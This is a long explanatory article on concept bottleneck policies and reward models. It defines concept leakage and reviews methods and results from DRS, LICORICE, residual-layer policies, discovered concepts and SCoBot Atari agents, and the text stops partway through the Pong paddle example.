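# Concept bottleneck reward and policy models and the problem of concept leakage

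## Concept bottlenecks and what it means for one to leak

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that scores its input on a short list of human-named properties, called *concepts*, and then computes its output from those scores alone. Given an x-ray of a knee, for example, it might score "bone spurs", "narrow joint space" and a few other things a radiologist would look for, then predict the severity of the arthritis from them. Each concept has an agreed meaning, so annotators can mark it true or false or rate it with a number. The design appeals to people who have to answer for a model's decisions, because they can read the scores, dispute one and see how the output would change if it were different. Its known weakness is *concept leakage*, in which the scores come to carry information beyond what their names describe.

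Nearly all the evidence on leakage comes from image classifiers. A model that chooses actions or assigns rewards can have the same structure, but applying the classifier results to such models is an inference.

### Policies and reward models

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. It chooses actions using a *policy*, a function that takes the current state and returns a probability for each available action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. The state is the temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and one policy the thermostat might learn is "on below 70, otherwise off". Anyone can check that rule by reading it. A neural network that plays a video game from raw pixels is also a policy, but it has millions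 of learned numbers instead of a single threshold.

The thermostat's reward is easy to write down. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to a question, so developers of language models learn one from people's choices. A *reward model* takes a prompt and a response and returns one number for how good the response is. To train it, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry rule is the usual way to connect such choices to scores. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

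P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A lead of one point means a 73 percent chance of winning, whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. Only the difference counts. Training lowers the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is 0.31 when the model puts the chosen response a point ahead and 1.31 when it puts it a point behind.

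Lambert describes the standard reward model as a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score. A developer who sees 4.2 for one response and 3.1 for another cannot tell from those numbers whether accuracy, politeness or length made the difference. One attempt to fix this is to put a list of named concepts between the text and the reward.

### A decision head on top of a concept encoder

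Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its name and its standard form. The idea itself was older. They point to systems from 2009 that recognized faces and animals through named attributes, and that ordinary neural networks soon beat on accuracy. But later work takes its definitions from the 2020 paper, which writes the model as one function applied to another:

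ŷ = f(g(x)).

The *concept encoder* g turns the raw input x into k scores, one for each named concept. The *decision head* f computes the output ŷ from those k scores alone. In a policy, x is the agent's observation and f returns an action. In a reward model, x is a prompt with a response and f returns the reward.

An ordinary network can be turned into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one of its layers to k units and adding a loss that pulls each unit toward the label of its concept. Every training example then needs concept labels c as well as the correct output y. Koh and colleagues trained such models on about 36,000 knee x-rays with 10 clinical concepts, and on nearly 12,000 photographs of birds with 112 attributes such as wing color, where the output was one of 200 species. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, where the best versions had a typical error of 0.418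 on a four-level severity scale, against 0.441 for a network without concepts. It did reduce accuracy on the birds, by an amount that depended on how the model was trained.

They compared three ways of training the two halves.

| Training | What the concept encoder g minimizes | What the decision head f minimizes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | concept loss(g(x), c) | task loss(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | concept loss(g(x), c) | task loss(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
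| Joint | task loss(f(g(x)), y) + λ · concept loss(g(x), c) | the same sum, at the same time |

In independent training, the head learns from the true concept labels and receives the encoder's imperfect scores only once the model is in use. In sequential training, the encoder still learns only from concept labels, but the head trains on the encoder's scores and can adjust to their errors. Joint training also trains the encoder on the task loss. The weight λ determines how heavily the loss penalizes departures from the concept labels. The model becomes an ordinary network as λ approaches zero and approaches the sequential version as λ goes to infinity. On the birds, joint training had a species error rate of 19.9 percent, compared with about 24 percent for independent and sequential training and 17.5 percent for an unconstrained network.

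The task loss in these formulas doesn't have to use class labels, so they could also apply to reward models and policies, though Koh and colleagues tried neither. A reward model could use the Bradley-Terry loss, with the person's choice in place of y. A policy that learns by trial and error has no correct y, so it would have to learn from the reward it collects instead.

The form of the scores matters as much as the training. A *soft score* is a continuous number such as 0.73, usually read as the model's confidence that the concept is present. A *hard score* is that number rounded to yes or no before it reaches the decision head. Some models, including the sequential and joint bird models, instead pass on the logit, the unbounded number that σ converts to 0.73. Comparisons between "hard" and "soft" models need care because the labels often refer to more than rounding. *Leakage and Interpretability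 in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses "hard" for yes-or-no scores with independent training and "soft" for probabilities with joint training, so its hard and soft models differ in both score type and training method.

### Intervention

An *intervention* replaces a predicted concept score with another value, often the true one, and recomputes the output. The ability to intervene is the main advantage of a bottleneck over an ordinary network, and it has two uses.

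One is correction. A radiologist who notices that a bone spur the model reported is really a flaw in the image can set that score to "absent" and get a new severity grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with their true labels. Replacing two of the ten concepts cut the error on x-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that an expert can use the same mechanism to give the model a hint before it has processed the image.

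The other use is testing what the model relies on. A user can switch "narrow joint space" from yes to no and leave the other scores alone. If the predicted grade doesn't change, that score was not deciding this case. The same test on a game-playing policy would switch "opponent nearby" to no and check whether the chosen action changes. Koh and colleagues caution that such a test changes a number inside the model, not the knee itself, so it shows how the model uses a concept but not whether the concept causes anything in the world.

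Correction does not always help. On the x-rays, a joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when true labels replaced its own scores. On the birds, the joint model was the most accurate of the three bottlenecks but the only one that intervention failed to improve. Feeding its head probabilities instead of logits made intervention work, but raised its error from 19.9 to 22.4 percent. Using logits may be part of the reason intervention failed, since a logit has no true value to copy in and the experimenters had to pick an extreme value from the training data. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, call the general problem intervention harm. They also find it when an overseer corrects only a few concepts, as a busy overseer would.

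If a concept score contains only information about the concept it is named for, correcting the score should usually help a head that has learned to use it sensibly. When the correction makes the model worse instead, one explanation is that the head had come to depend on other information in the score, which the correction removed.

### What counts as leakage

Defining leakage requires *mutual information*, a concept from information theory. The mutual information of two quantities A and B, written I(A; B), is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. For example, a truthful report of a fair coin toss carries one bit of information about that toss and none about the toss of another coin.

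Concept leakage means that concept scores carry information beyond what the concept labels carry. This can happen even when every label is right. For example, suppose a reward model has the concept "polite". Half of all responses are polite and, independently, half are long. The people comparing responses tend to prefer long ones. The encoder gives 0.9 to polite long responses, 0.8 to polite short ones, 0.2 to rude long ones and 0.1 to rude short ones. Rounding these scores always gives the correct label, so *concept accuracy*, the share of scores that match their labels, is 100 percent. But the scores also reveal whether a response is long, which is a full bit of information that the label "polite" does not contain. A flexible enough decision head can use the politeness score to reward length.

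The literature distinguishes two kinds, according to what the extra information is about. Write Cᵢ for the true label of concept i, Ĉᵢ for its score and Y for the final output the model should give. In Espinosa Zarlenga's version:

- *Task leakage*: the score tells more about the final output than the true label does, I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).
- *Inter-concept leakage*: the score tells more about some other concept than the true label does, I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

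The comparison with the true label matters because even correctly labelled concepts overlap. Knowing that a bird has black wings helps predict both its species and whether its plumage is dark, so a score for black wings should carry information about both. Only information beyond what the true label carries counts as leakage. In the politeness example, there is task leakage because length predicts which response people choose. If "long" were also a named concept, there would be inter-concept leakage too.

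Papers define leakage differently, and the same model can leak under one definition but not another. Parisini and colleagues train models on an artificial task where the output is "yes" if either of two concepts is present. The two concept labels fully determine the output, but the soft score for one concept still varied with the value of the other and with the output, which counts as leakage under the definitions above. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead define leakage as I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information all the scores together give about the output once all the labels are known. In the either-or task this quantity must be zero, because the labels already determine the output. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) uses "task leakage" to mean I(Y; X | C) > 0, which holds when the raw input contains information about the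 output that the labels don't. This is a property of the list of concepts and holds before any model is trained.

When that last condition holds, most authors call the list *incomplete*. A *complete concept set* contains everything in the input that matters for the output, and real lists seldom do. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list. If the biopsy holds any trace of that spread, training can push this information into the tumor grade score, because doing so lowers the task loss. Incompleteness is therefore one cause of leakage, but the either-or task shows that leakage can also occur with a complete list.

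When the list of concepts is incomplete, some designers add a *side channel*, a second path from the input to the decision head that skips the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga counts information on that path as leakage too. It is more useful to distinguish side channels from leakage, because a model can have concept scores with little leakage and hardly use them. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports that one architecture had almost no leakage in its concept scores because it predicted the label from the image rather than from the concepts.

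Rounding would stop the leak in the politeness example, since 0.9 and 0.8 both become "yes", but it does not prevent leakage in general. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, attributed leakage mainly to soft scores, but found that a modest number of hard scores can also carry more information than expected. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, misread this as the opposite result, that hard scores leak more.

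### Three failures that look alike

Someone who finds a bottleneck model behaving badly may be looking at any of three faults, and they call for different repairs.

The simplest failure is a wrong concept score, as when the encoder reports a bone spur where there is none. Checking scores against labels on fresh examples finds such errors, and correcting the score usually helps. But Koh and colleagues warn that if the validation data share a quirk with the training data, an encoder can rely on the quirk and still look accurate. A wrong score is not in itself leakage. Parisini and colleagues make this distinction in their definition, attributing the problem to poor concept learning when a score carries less information about the output than the true label does.

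A model can also score a concept correctly and then use it when it should not. Koh and colleagues imagine that knee swelling is correlated with arthritis but does not cause it. A bottleneck that includes "swelling" can score it perfectly and base the arthritis grade on it. Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer wanted. The same would hold for a reward model that gives a large weight to an accurately scored "length" concept. In such cases the bottleneck works as intended, because the cue is listed under its own name and intervening on its score shows how much it affects the output. The designer can fix the problem by dropping the concept or changing the head.

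When a model leaks, its concept scores are correct and the concepts are appropriate to use, but its decision depends partly on other information carried in the scores. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates this with a model that classifies people as male or female and whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team. High concept accuracy does not rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models on synthetic images, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01, and both had perfect concept and task accuracy. When they replaced all the scores with true concept labels, one model did as well as a head trained on true labels, and the other fell 67 percentage points short.

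Researchers disagree about how closely leakage is related to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on features that predict success in training but that its designer didn't want it to use. Makonnen and colleagues call leakage an instance of shortcut learning. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that shortcuts occur in every kind of neural network, and that treating the two as the same hides where they come from. The examples support distinguishing them. Swelling is a possible shortcut that involves no leakage. When the score for tumor grade also encodes the cancer's spread, that is leakage but not a shortcut, because a doctor *should* consider the spread, and the problem is only that nobody can see the model using it. The basketball team is both leakage and a shortcut, which is probably the worst case for a policy or a reward model, because the list of concepts then falsely reassures people about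 the shortcuts it was supposed to expose.

*Data leakage*, finally, is a mostly different problem with a similar name. In the familiar case, test data get into the training set and make the model look better than it is. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) defines it more broadly, as a spurious relationship between inputs and target created by how the data were collected, sampled or pre-processed. It is common. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, cites a running survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that had reached 648 affected papers in 30 fields by mid-2024. Data leakage is a fault in the evaluation, and a clean split between training and test data prevents the familiar case. A clean split does not prevent concept leakage, and an ordinary test score does not reveal it, because the accuracy it adds can hold up on new data.

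## Building a policy that acts through named concepts

A policy produces its own training examples, because the states it visits depend on how it acts, whereas a classifier learns from a fixed set of labeled examples. This difference complicates every step of building a concept bottleneck. The designer has to choose concepts that may only prove useful many moves later, get labels for states that a half-trained agent has not reached yet, and train an encoder and a decision head while the data keep changing.

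### Choosing the concepts

Designers usually pick concepts by hand, train a policy, see how well it does and try again. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) proposes an algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), that picks k concepts from a longer list of candidates before the concept policy is trained. People or a language model can supply the candidates.

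The algorithm starts from the fact that a list of yes-or-no concepts sorts the states of a game into groups. States with the same answer for every concept fall into the same group, and the decision head has to treat them alike because it cannot distinguish them. Reinforcement learning theorists call this grouping a *state abstraction*. Grouping two states does harm only when they require different actions.

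To put a number on the cost, Raman and colleagues use the Q-value Q(s, a), the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Rewards further away count for less: a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The distance between two states is the largest difference in Q-value over all actions:

D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|.

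The *abstraction error* ε of a concept list is the largest distance between any two states that the list fails to separate. An existing theorem about state abstractions then limits how much reward the list can cost. If V\*(s) is the expected reward of the best unrestricted policy and V꜀(s) that of the best policy that sees only the concepts,

V\*(s) − V꜀(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)².

In a small example, four states form a ring, and the agent can step left, step right or stay. It earns one point for each turn in state 1 or 3 and nothing elsewhere, and the designer may use only one concept. The concept "the state's number is even" works well because it separates states 1 and 3, where the agent should stay, from states 2 and 4, where it should move. A policy with that concept earns 9.5. The concept "the number is divisible by 3" separates only state 3 from the rest, so the policy must treat states 1,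 2 and 4 alike. It gets one of them wrong, because the agent should stay in state 1 but leave states 2 and 4, and it earns 9.1.

These rewards match a discount factor of 0.9 and a random starting state, so we can check the bound. The first concept has ε = 0 and loses nothing. The second has ε = 1.9, because staying is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2. For the second concept, the bound allows a loss of up to 380, but no policy in this game can earn more than 10, and the average loss is about 0.4. The bound is a reason to prefer lists with a small ε, but it is far too loose to predict how well a policy will do.

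DRS looks for the k concepts that minimize the summed distance over all pairs of states those concepts fail to distinguish. The concepts must also distinguish a minimum share (75 percent in the experiments) of the pairs in which an already trained agent takes different actions. Very few of the possible concept combinations occur in play. Pong had 228 candidate concepts, but 200,000 steps of play contained only 1,951 distinct combinations. Selection took less than ten minutes in every environment.

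A variant called DRS-log accounts for encoder errors. If a concept score is right with probability δ, two states that truly differ on that concept get different scores with probability δ² + (1 − δ)², which is 0.905 at 95 percent accuracy and 0.745 at 85 percent. The variant therefore favors concept lists in which several concepts separate the same important pairs of states.

Raman and colleagues prove that DRS finds the smallest possible ε, but their proof requires the algorithm to separate pairs strictly in order of distance. They dropped that rule in their tests because it lowered rewards, so only the experiments support the version they tested. The experiments used CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), MiniGrid (fetching a key to open a door), the Atari games Pong and Boxing, and a simulator of insulin dosing. With perfect concept scores and a quarter of the candidates, DRS beat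 random choice and two simpler selection rules everywhere except in Pong. Its lead was 159 percent in CartPole and 5 percent in Boxing. In MiniGrid, it kept an average of three of the four concepts for the direction the agent faces, which the simpler rules left out.

A second experiment tested the chosen concepts under intervention, this time with encoders that made errors. Outside CartPole, the experimenters had cut training short to make correction more necessary. They then replaced a random half of the concept scores with true values. Policies with DRS concepts outperformed all the alternatives, by 40 percent in CartPole, 87 percent in MiniGrid, 4 percent in Pong and 0.5 percent in Boxing. DRS was already ahead before correction, so these margins do not measure how much correction helped. In CartPole, correcting half the scores raised the DRS policy's reward by only 7 percent, and correcting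 three quarters raised it by 30 percent.

DRS requires an already trained agent and its Q-values, so it doesn't remove the need for an opaque policy, though in MiniGrid a briefly trained one was good enough. It probably also cannot distinguish legitimate cues from unintended ones. If the trained agent's expected reward depends on a cue in the candidate list, DRS will count that cue as relevant, and a person still has to decide whether it belongs there.

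The abstraction error can also measure how incomplete a concept list is for a policy. When a list fails to distinguish states that need different actions, a policy could earn more reward by encoding the difference in its concept scores. The pressure toward leakage known from image classifiers should therefore exist here too, though this is an inference that Raman and colleagues did not test. But their learned encoders passed logits to the decision head to preserve information, so the scores could carry more than the yes-or-no answers that the theory assumes.

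### Getting the labels

No one has to label states by hand when a simulator can report the true concepts at every step, or when the agent computes its concepts from the positions of objects, as the SCoBots built for Atari games do. Otherwise someone has to label them. The usual training method needs a label for every state the agent visits, which can mean millions of labels.

Ye, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *LICORICE*, cut this to a few hundred or a few thousand. Their algorithm works in rounds:

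1. Divide the label budget evenly among the rounds, of which there were two to five in the main experiments.
2. Run the current policy and keep a random 2 or 10 percent of the states it visits, until the pool is 4 or 10 times as large as the round's budget. Neighboring frames of a game are almost identical, so skipping most of them usually gives a more varied pool.
3. Train five separate concept models on the labels so far, and request labels for the states on which they disagree most. If three models answer "door open" and two answer "door closed", the disagreement is 0.4, the share outside the majority. For a continuous concept it is the variance of the five predictions. Repeat in batches until the round's budget runs out.
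4. Train the concept encoder on all the labels collected so far, then freeze it.
5. Train the decision head on reward with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The improved policy collects the states for the next round.

Labeling is split into rounds because an untrained agent sees only the start of a game. An agent that never finds the key never produces an image of an open door, so using all the labels at the outset would leave the encoder untrained on later states. In CartPole with image input, using one round instead of four cut the reward from 100 to 53 percent of the maximum.

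The table gives rewards as a share of what PPO achieves when it receives the true concepts. One label covers all the concepts in a state, so 300 labels in DoorKey, which has 12 concepts, contain 3,600 values. The "best rival" is the best of three simpler ways to use the same number of labels.

| Environment | Labeled states, LICORICE | Labeled states, unlimited budget | Reward, LICORICE | Reward, best rival | Reward, GPT-4o labels |
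|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 500 | 4 million | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| DoorKey | 300 | 4 million | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 1 million | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

With unlimited labels, the standard method scored between 0.97 and 1.00, so LICORICE performed almost as well. However, the labels in these experiments came from the games' source code or memory, not from people, and stood in for perfect annotators. The last column shows the results when the vision-language model GPT-4o did the labeling instead. The agents still did fairly well in DynamicObstacles and DoorKey, where GPT-4o mislabeled 13 and 30 percent of concept values, but not in Boxing and Pong, where it mislabeled more than 80 percent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide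 to how well current models would label the same games.

The Pong results show that reward alone is an unreliable way to judge a concept policy. With only 1,000 labels, the agent reached 99 percent of the maximum reward while its encoder got 65 percent of the concept values wrong. The error rate is high partly because each concept in Pong has between 88 and 704 possible values, and a near miss counts as an error. The decision head also trains on the encoder's output, mistakes included, so it can presumably learn to play well from scores that are wrong in a consistent way, but a person who reads the ball's position off those scores gets the wrong position.

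Two features of LICORICE should limit leakage. The encoder learns only from concept labels, so training on reward does not push it to encode anything else. For multiple-choice concepts, the head receives the most likely value instead of the probabilities. These features don't rule out leakage, since Mahinpei and colleagues found unexpected information even in hard concept scores. Ye and colleagues did not test LICORICE for leakage.

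They tested intervention in their three environments with multiple-choice concepts. They changed each concept value at random with probability 0.2, which lowered the reward, and then restored the true values one concept at a time, which raised it again. In DoorKey, changing only the score for whether the door was open could change the agent's next action. The head evidently responds sensibly to true values. But the errors in this test were random ones that the experimenters had added, and a head has no chance to adapt to those during training. Correcting the encoder's own habitual errors could have a different effect.

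### Training the encoder and the head together

LICORICE alternates between the two halves of the model. When labels are plentiful, a designer can train both at once. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, does this for teams of agents with what the dissertation calls concept bottleneck policies. Training follows the joint scheme of Koh and colleagues, with reward in place of class labels, and minimizes

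L = L_RL + λ · L_C.

L_RL is the loss of whatever reinforcement learning algorithm the designer uses, in this case PPO. L_C adds up the errors on the concepts, with squared error for numeric concepts and log loss for yes-or-no concepts. The simulator supplies the true concept values at each step.

Grupen trained such agents in games including Collaborative Cooking, in which two agents share a kitchen and deliver tomato soup. With λ up to 0.5, they earned as much reward as ordinary PPO agents. Above 0.75 the reward fell, and at 5 or more it dropped to zero in every kitchen but the simplest. Grupen attributes this collapse to the concept loss dominating each update, so that the agent learns to predict the concepts but not to cook. In the simplest kitchen, a version in which the reward had no influence on the encoder, similar to sequential training, did about as well as joint training. Grupen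 did not test this version in the other kitchens, so it is unclear whether it would avoid the collapse there.

Grupen takes the match with PPO as evidence that the concept list was sufficient for the task, but a policy with an incomplete list could also match PPO if its scores leaked the missing information. The labels constrain the scores least when λ is low. In another of the games, replacing all the scores with true values lowered the reward slightly, which Grupen reads as a sign of some leakage.

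Reward alone does not show whether two cooking agents are working together, so the dissertation tests this by intervening on the trained agents. Grupen overwrote everything each agent's bottleneck contained about its teammate. In one pair the reward collapsed, and recordings showed that one agent had been fetching tomatoes while the other carried dishes. In another pair the reward did not change, because each agent had been cooking alone on its own side. Similarly, if overwriting what an agent's bottleneck contains about the agent itself leaves the team's reward unchanged, that agent was probably not contributing.

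Grupen overwrote the teammate concepts one at a time, and only overwriting the teammate's orientation lowered performance. Unfamiliar inputs can lower a network's performance on their own, so Grupen repeated the test with orientation values typical of normal play, and performance still dropped. Agents trained without an orientation concept came to depend on whether the teammate was holding soup.

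Grupen concludes that the agents coordinate through one brittle signal. That is plausible, but the result would be the same if the orientation score leaked other information. The head received a set of continuous numbers for orientation, which could also have encoded information about where the teammate was or what it was about to do. Overwriting the score removes that information along with the orientation. The test shows which score the policy depends on, but concluding that the policy depends on the named concept requires evidence that the score contains little else.

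### Adding a residual layer

A designer who suspects that the concept list is incomplete can let the policy use information outside the list. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) add an optional *residual layer*, a set of unnamed numbers that the model computes from the observation and passes to the head with the concept scores. During training, they decorrelate this layer from the concepts so that the layer repeats less of what the concepts already cover. They call a policy with a residual layer "soft" and one without it "hard", but these terms are unrelated to soft and hard concept scores.

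The test was a game of tag in which robots defend a goal against an equal number of attackers. The policy without a residual layer used five kinds of concept: whether an opponent was within tagging range, which strategy the attackers were following, which opponent to target, and the opponents' orientations and positions. The policy with a residual layer used only the first three, so information about orientations and positions had to pass through the layer's unnamed numbers. The training loss was again the sum of a reward term and a concept term. A single-agent version of this method used millions of labels in the comparison with LICORICE. The table shows the share of games the defenders won.

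| Game | Five concepts, no residual | Three concepts and residual | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Real robots, true concepts supplied | 0.95 | 0.00 | not applicable |

In simulation, the policies with concepts did better than the one without, and much better when they had all five. The extra supervision from concept labels seems to have helped the network pick out relevant information. But the comparison slightly overstates the benefit of concepts, because the policy without them had learned very badly. With the real robots, it drove in circles and tagged constantly, whatever its opponents did.

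The residual layer supplied information that the named concepts lacked. In the two-against-two simulation, a policy with three concepts won 51 percent of its games with the layer and only 23 percent without it. But the layer also made the policy harder to correct on the real robots, which moved differently from the simulated ones and caused the encoders to make errors. Supplying the true concepts raised the five-concept policy's win rate from 25 to 95 percent but did not improve the policy with the residual layer. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the difference to orientation and position, which had no named scores to correct in the second policy. A further test supports this explanation: the five-concept policy won 20 percent of its games when they corrected only range, strategy and target, and 80 percent when they corrected only orientation and position.

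Correcting more concepts did not always improve results. Correcting every concept except strategy gave 60 percent, less than correcting only orientation and position. The difference is about four of the 20 games played per setting on the real robots, so it could be chance. Zabounidis and colleagues suspect the effect is real, and that correcting range and target made the strategy predictions worse. If so, this policy shows the harm from partial intervention that Verghese and colleagues describe.

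The practical lesson for builders is to include whatever is most likely to go wrong in deployment among the named concepts. The experiment doesn't show how large a residual layer can be before it makes the concepts pointless. Zabounidis and colleagues expect interpretability to fall as the layer grows, but they did not vary its size separately from the concept list.

### Discovering concepts first and naming them later

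All these methods start from a list of named concepts. In another approach, the agent forms its own categories, and their meaning is worked out afterwards. This avoids both choosing concepts and labeling them.

Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, builds a bottleneck policy for Go on a 7 by 7 board. An ordinary agent first learns to play. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the internal activity of the agent's frozen encoder into 64 groups, and a new policy learns to choose moves from the group number alone. The bottleneck is very narrow because the group number carries at most six bits. The restricted policy still beat the Go program GnuGo in about 99 percent of games, as often as the original agent did.

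Pravetz calls the groups concepts and tests them by intervention. In each of 500 positions, the experiment replaced the group number with five others in turn, and the chosen move changed in 69.4 percent of the 2,500 cases. The concepts do cause the agent's decisions, as Pravetz claims, but the design made this result nearly certain because the policy has no other information about the position. The test could have failed only if the policy had learned to play the same move for most groups.

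A second test replaced the policy's moves with random legal ones whenever a particular group came up. For group 16, which covered 15 percent of positions, the win rate fell from 100 to 51.8 percent. For group 47, the most common at 33 percent, it fell by only 9.4 points. How often a policy uses a concept is therefore a bad measure of how much its performance depends on that concept, and this caution applies to named concepts too. The test shows that good moves matter in group 16's positions, but not what those positions have in common. Pravetz leaves matching the groups to descriptions in words for future work.

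The groups are also unstable. When Pravetz repeated the clustering from different random starts, the agreement between the groupings was 0.214, where 1 means identical and 0 means chance. A second measure, which penalizes differences near a boundary less, gave 0.587, so the groupings had something in common. But a name that fits group 16 in one run may not fit any group in the next. The high win rates are also somewhat suspect. One agent trained by imitation won 98 percent of its games under the restricted policy, even though it assigned every position to a single group and so had only one response to everything. In the Atari game Breakout, the reward per life with this method dropped from 15.1 to 0.3, the level of random play, because the groups did not capture which way the ball was moving.

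*Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to named concepts. Each agent in a team compresses its recent history into a small number of concepts, 8 to 24 in the experiments, and estimates the value of its actions from them. Each concept is a list of numbers rather than a single score. During training, a second network has to reconstruct the agent's observation from the concepts, which keeps them tied to the game. After training, the researchers measure how strongly each concept affects the reconstruction of each part of the observation, and match every part to one concept. In one battle in the strategy game StarCraft, this method linked concept 9 to a particular enemy unit, and that concept's activity jumped as the team began to counterattack.

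The agents play well, with win rates above 90 percent on one of the hardest maps, but the concepts' names are less well supported. The main evidence for the names is the matching, a plot in which the concepts form separate clusters, and the account of the battle. The matching assigns each part of the observation to exactly one concept, even if several concepts carry information about it, so the procedure itself produces some of the neat correspondence. The reconstruction task also rewards concepts for holding as much of the observation as possible, which is the opposite of what a designer worried about leakage would want. Sun and colleagues show that performance suffers when they remove parts of the system or allow too few concepts, but their main experiments don't test whether editing a concept changes the agent's action as its name would predict.

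The definitions of leakage from the previous section can't be applied to discovered concepts, because they compare a score with a true label and discovered concepts have no labels. Someone who looks at examples of group 16 and decides that it means "my stones are under attack" can test this only by labeling new positions for that property and comparing the labels with the group. That brings back some of the labeling that discovery was supposed to avoid.

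## Finding unintended cues in object-based Atari agents

The best-known case of a concept bottleneck exposing an unintended cue in a policy is an agent that played the Atari game Pong by tracking its opponent instead of the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues trained it for *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (NeurIPS 2024), using a method that lets a person read an agent's decisions as a series of comparisons between objects in the game.

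### From objects to a decision tree

The agents are called SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, because information passes through two bottlenecks in a row. An agent chooses each action in three steps:

1. An object extractor turns the latest frames of the game into a list of objects. Each object has a class, such as "ball" or "enemy paddle", and properties such as its current and previous position, size and color.
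2. A relation extractor applies fixed formulas to these properties. It computes, for example, the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. The decision head picks an action from these relations. Designers can also let object properties through unchanged.

The experiments used the object extractor from *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023), which reads the objects from the memory of the emulated game console, though a trained vision model could be used instead. People wrote the relation formulas, so the agent learns only the third step.

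For that step, Delfosse and colleagues first train a small neural network with PPO, since networks are easy to train. They then use an algorithm called VIPER to train an easy-to-read decision tree that imitates the network's choices. A decision tree selects an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. In Skiing, for instance, one tree steered right because the left flag of the next gate was more than 15 pixels away.

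A designer can also remove objects, properties, relation formulas, particular pairs of objects, or actions from the bottleneck, which the paper calls *concept pruning*. It calls SCoBots "guided" if a person has pruned their concepts or, in some games, added extra reward. Guided agents trained in 7.6 hours on average, compared with 12.5 hours for unguided agents and 10.8 hours for ordinary deep agents.

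The experiments covered nine Atari games, with 20 million frames of training and three runs per agent. The deep agents learned from black-and-white images of the screen. The table gives average scores.

| Game | Random play | Human | Deep agent | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
| Bowling | 23.1 | 160.7 | 102.2 | 106.6 | 137.4 |
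| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 3,035 | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 20,182 | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,336 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
| Tennis | −23.8 | −8.3 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

SCoBots scored about as well as the deep agents or better in most games. The paper counts Boxing among its five wins, but only the unguided SCoBots beat the deep agents there. In Tennis, the guided agents averaged zero in every run, probably because they kept points from finishing.

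The deep agents were also fairly weak baselines. With an older version of the Atari software and different settings, the same kind of agent scored 13,297 in Kangaroo instead of 790. The table shows that an agent can play these games through named concepts, but not that it can score as well as a well-trained deep agent.

### The enemy paddle in Pong

In Pong, the agent and a computer-controlled enemy hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. The final score runs from −21 to 21, so the unguided SCoBots were winning easily. But when Delfosse and colleagues followed one tree's path to an action, they saw that the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of information about the ball.

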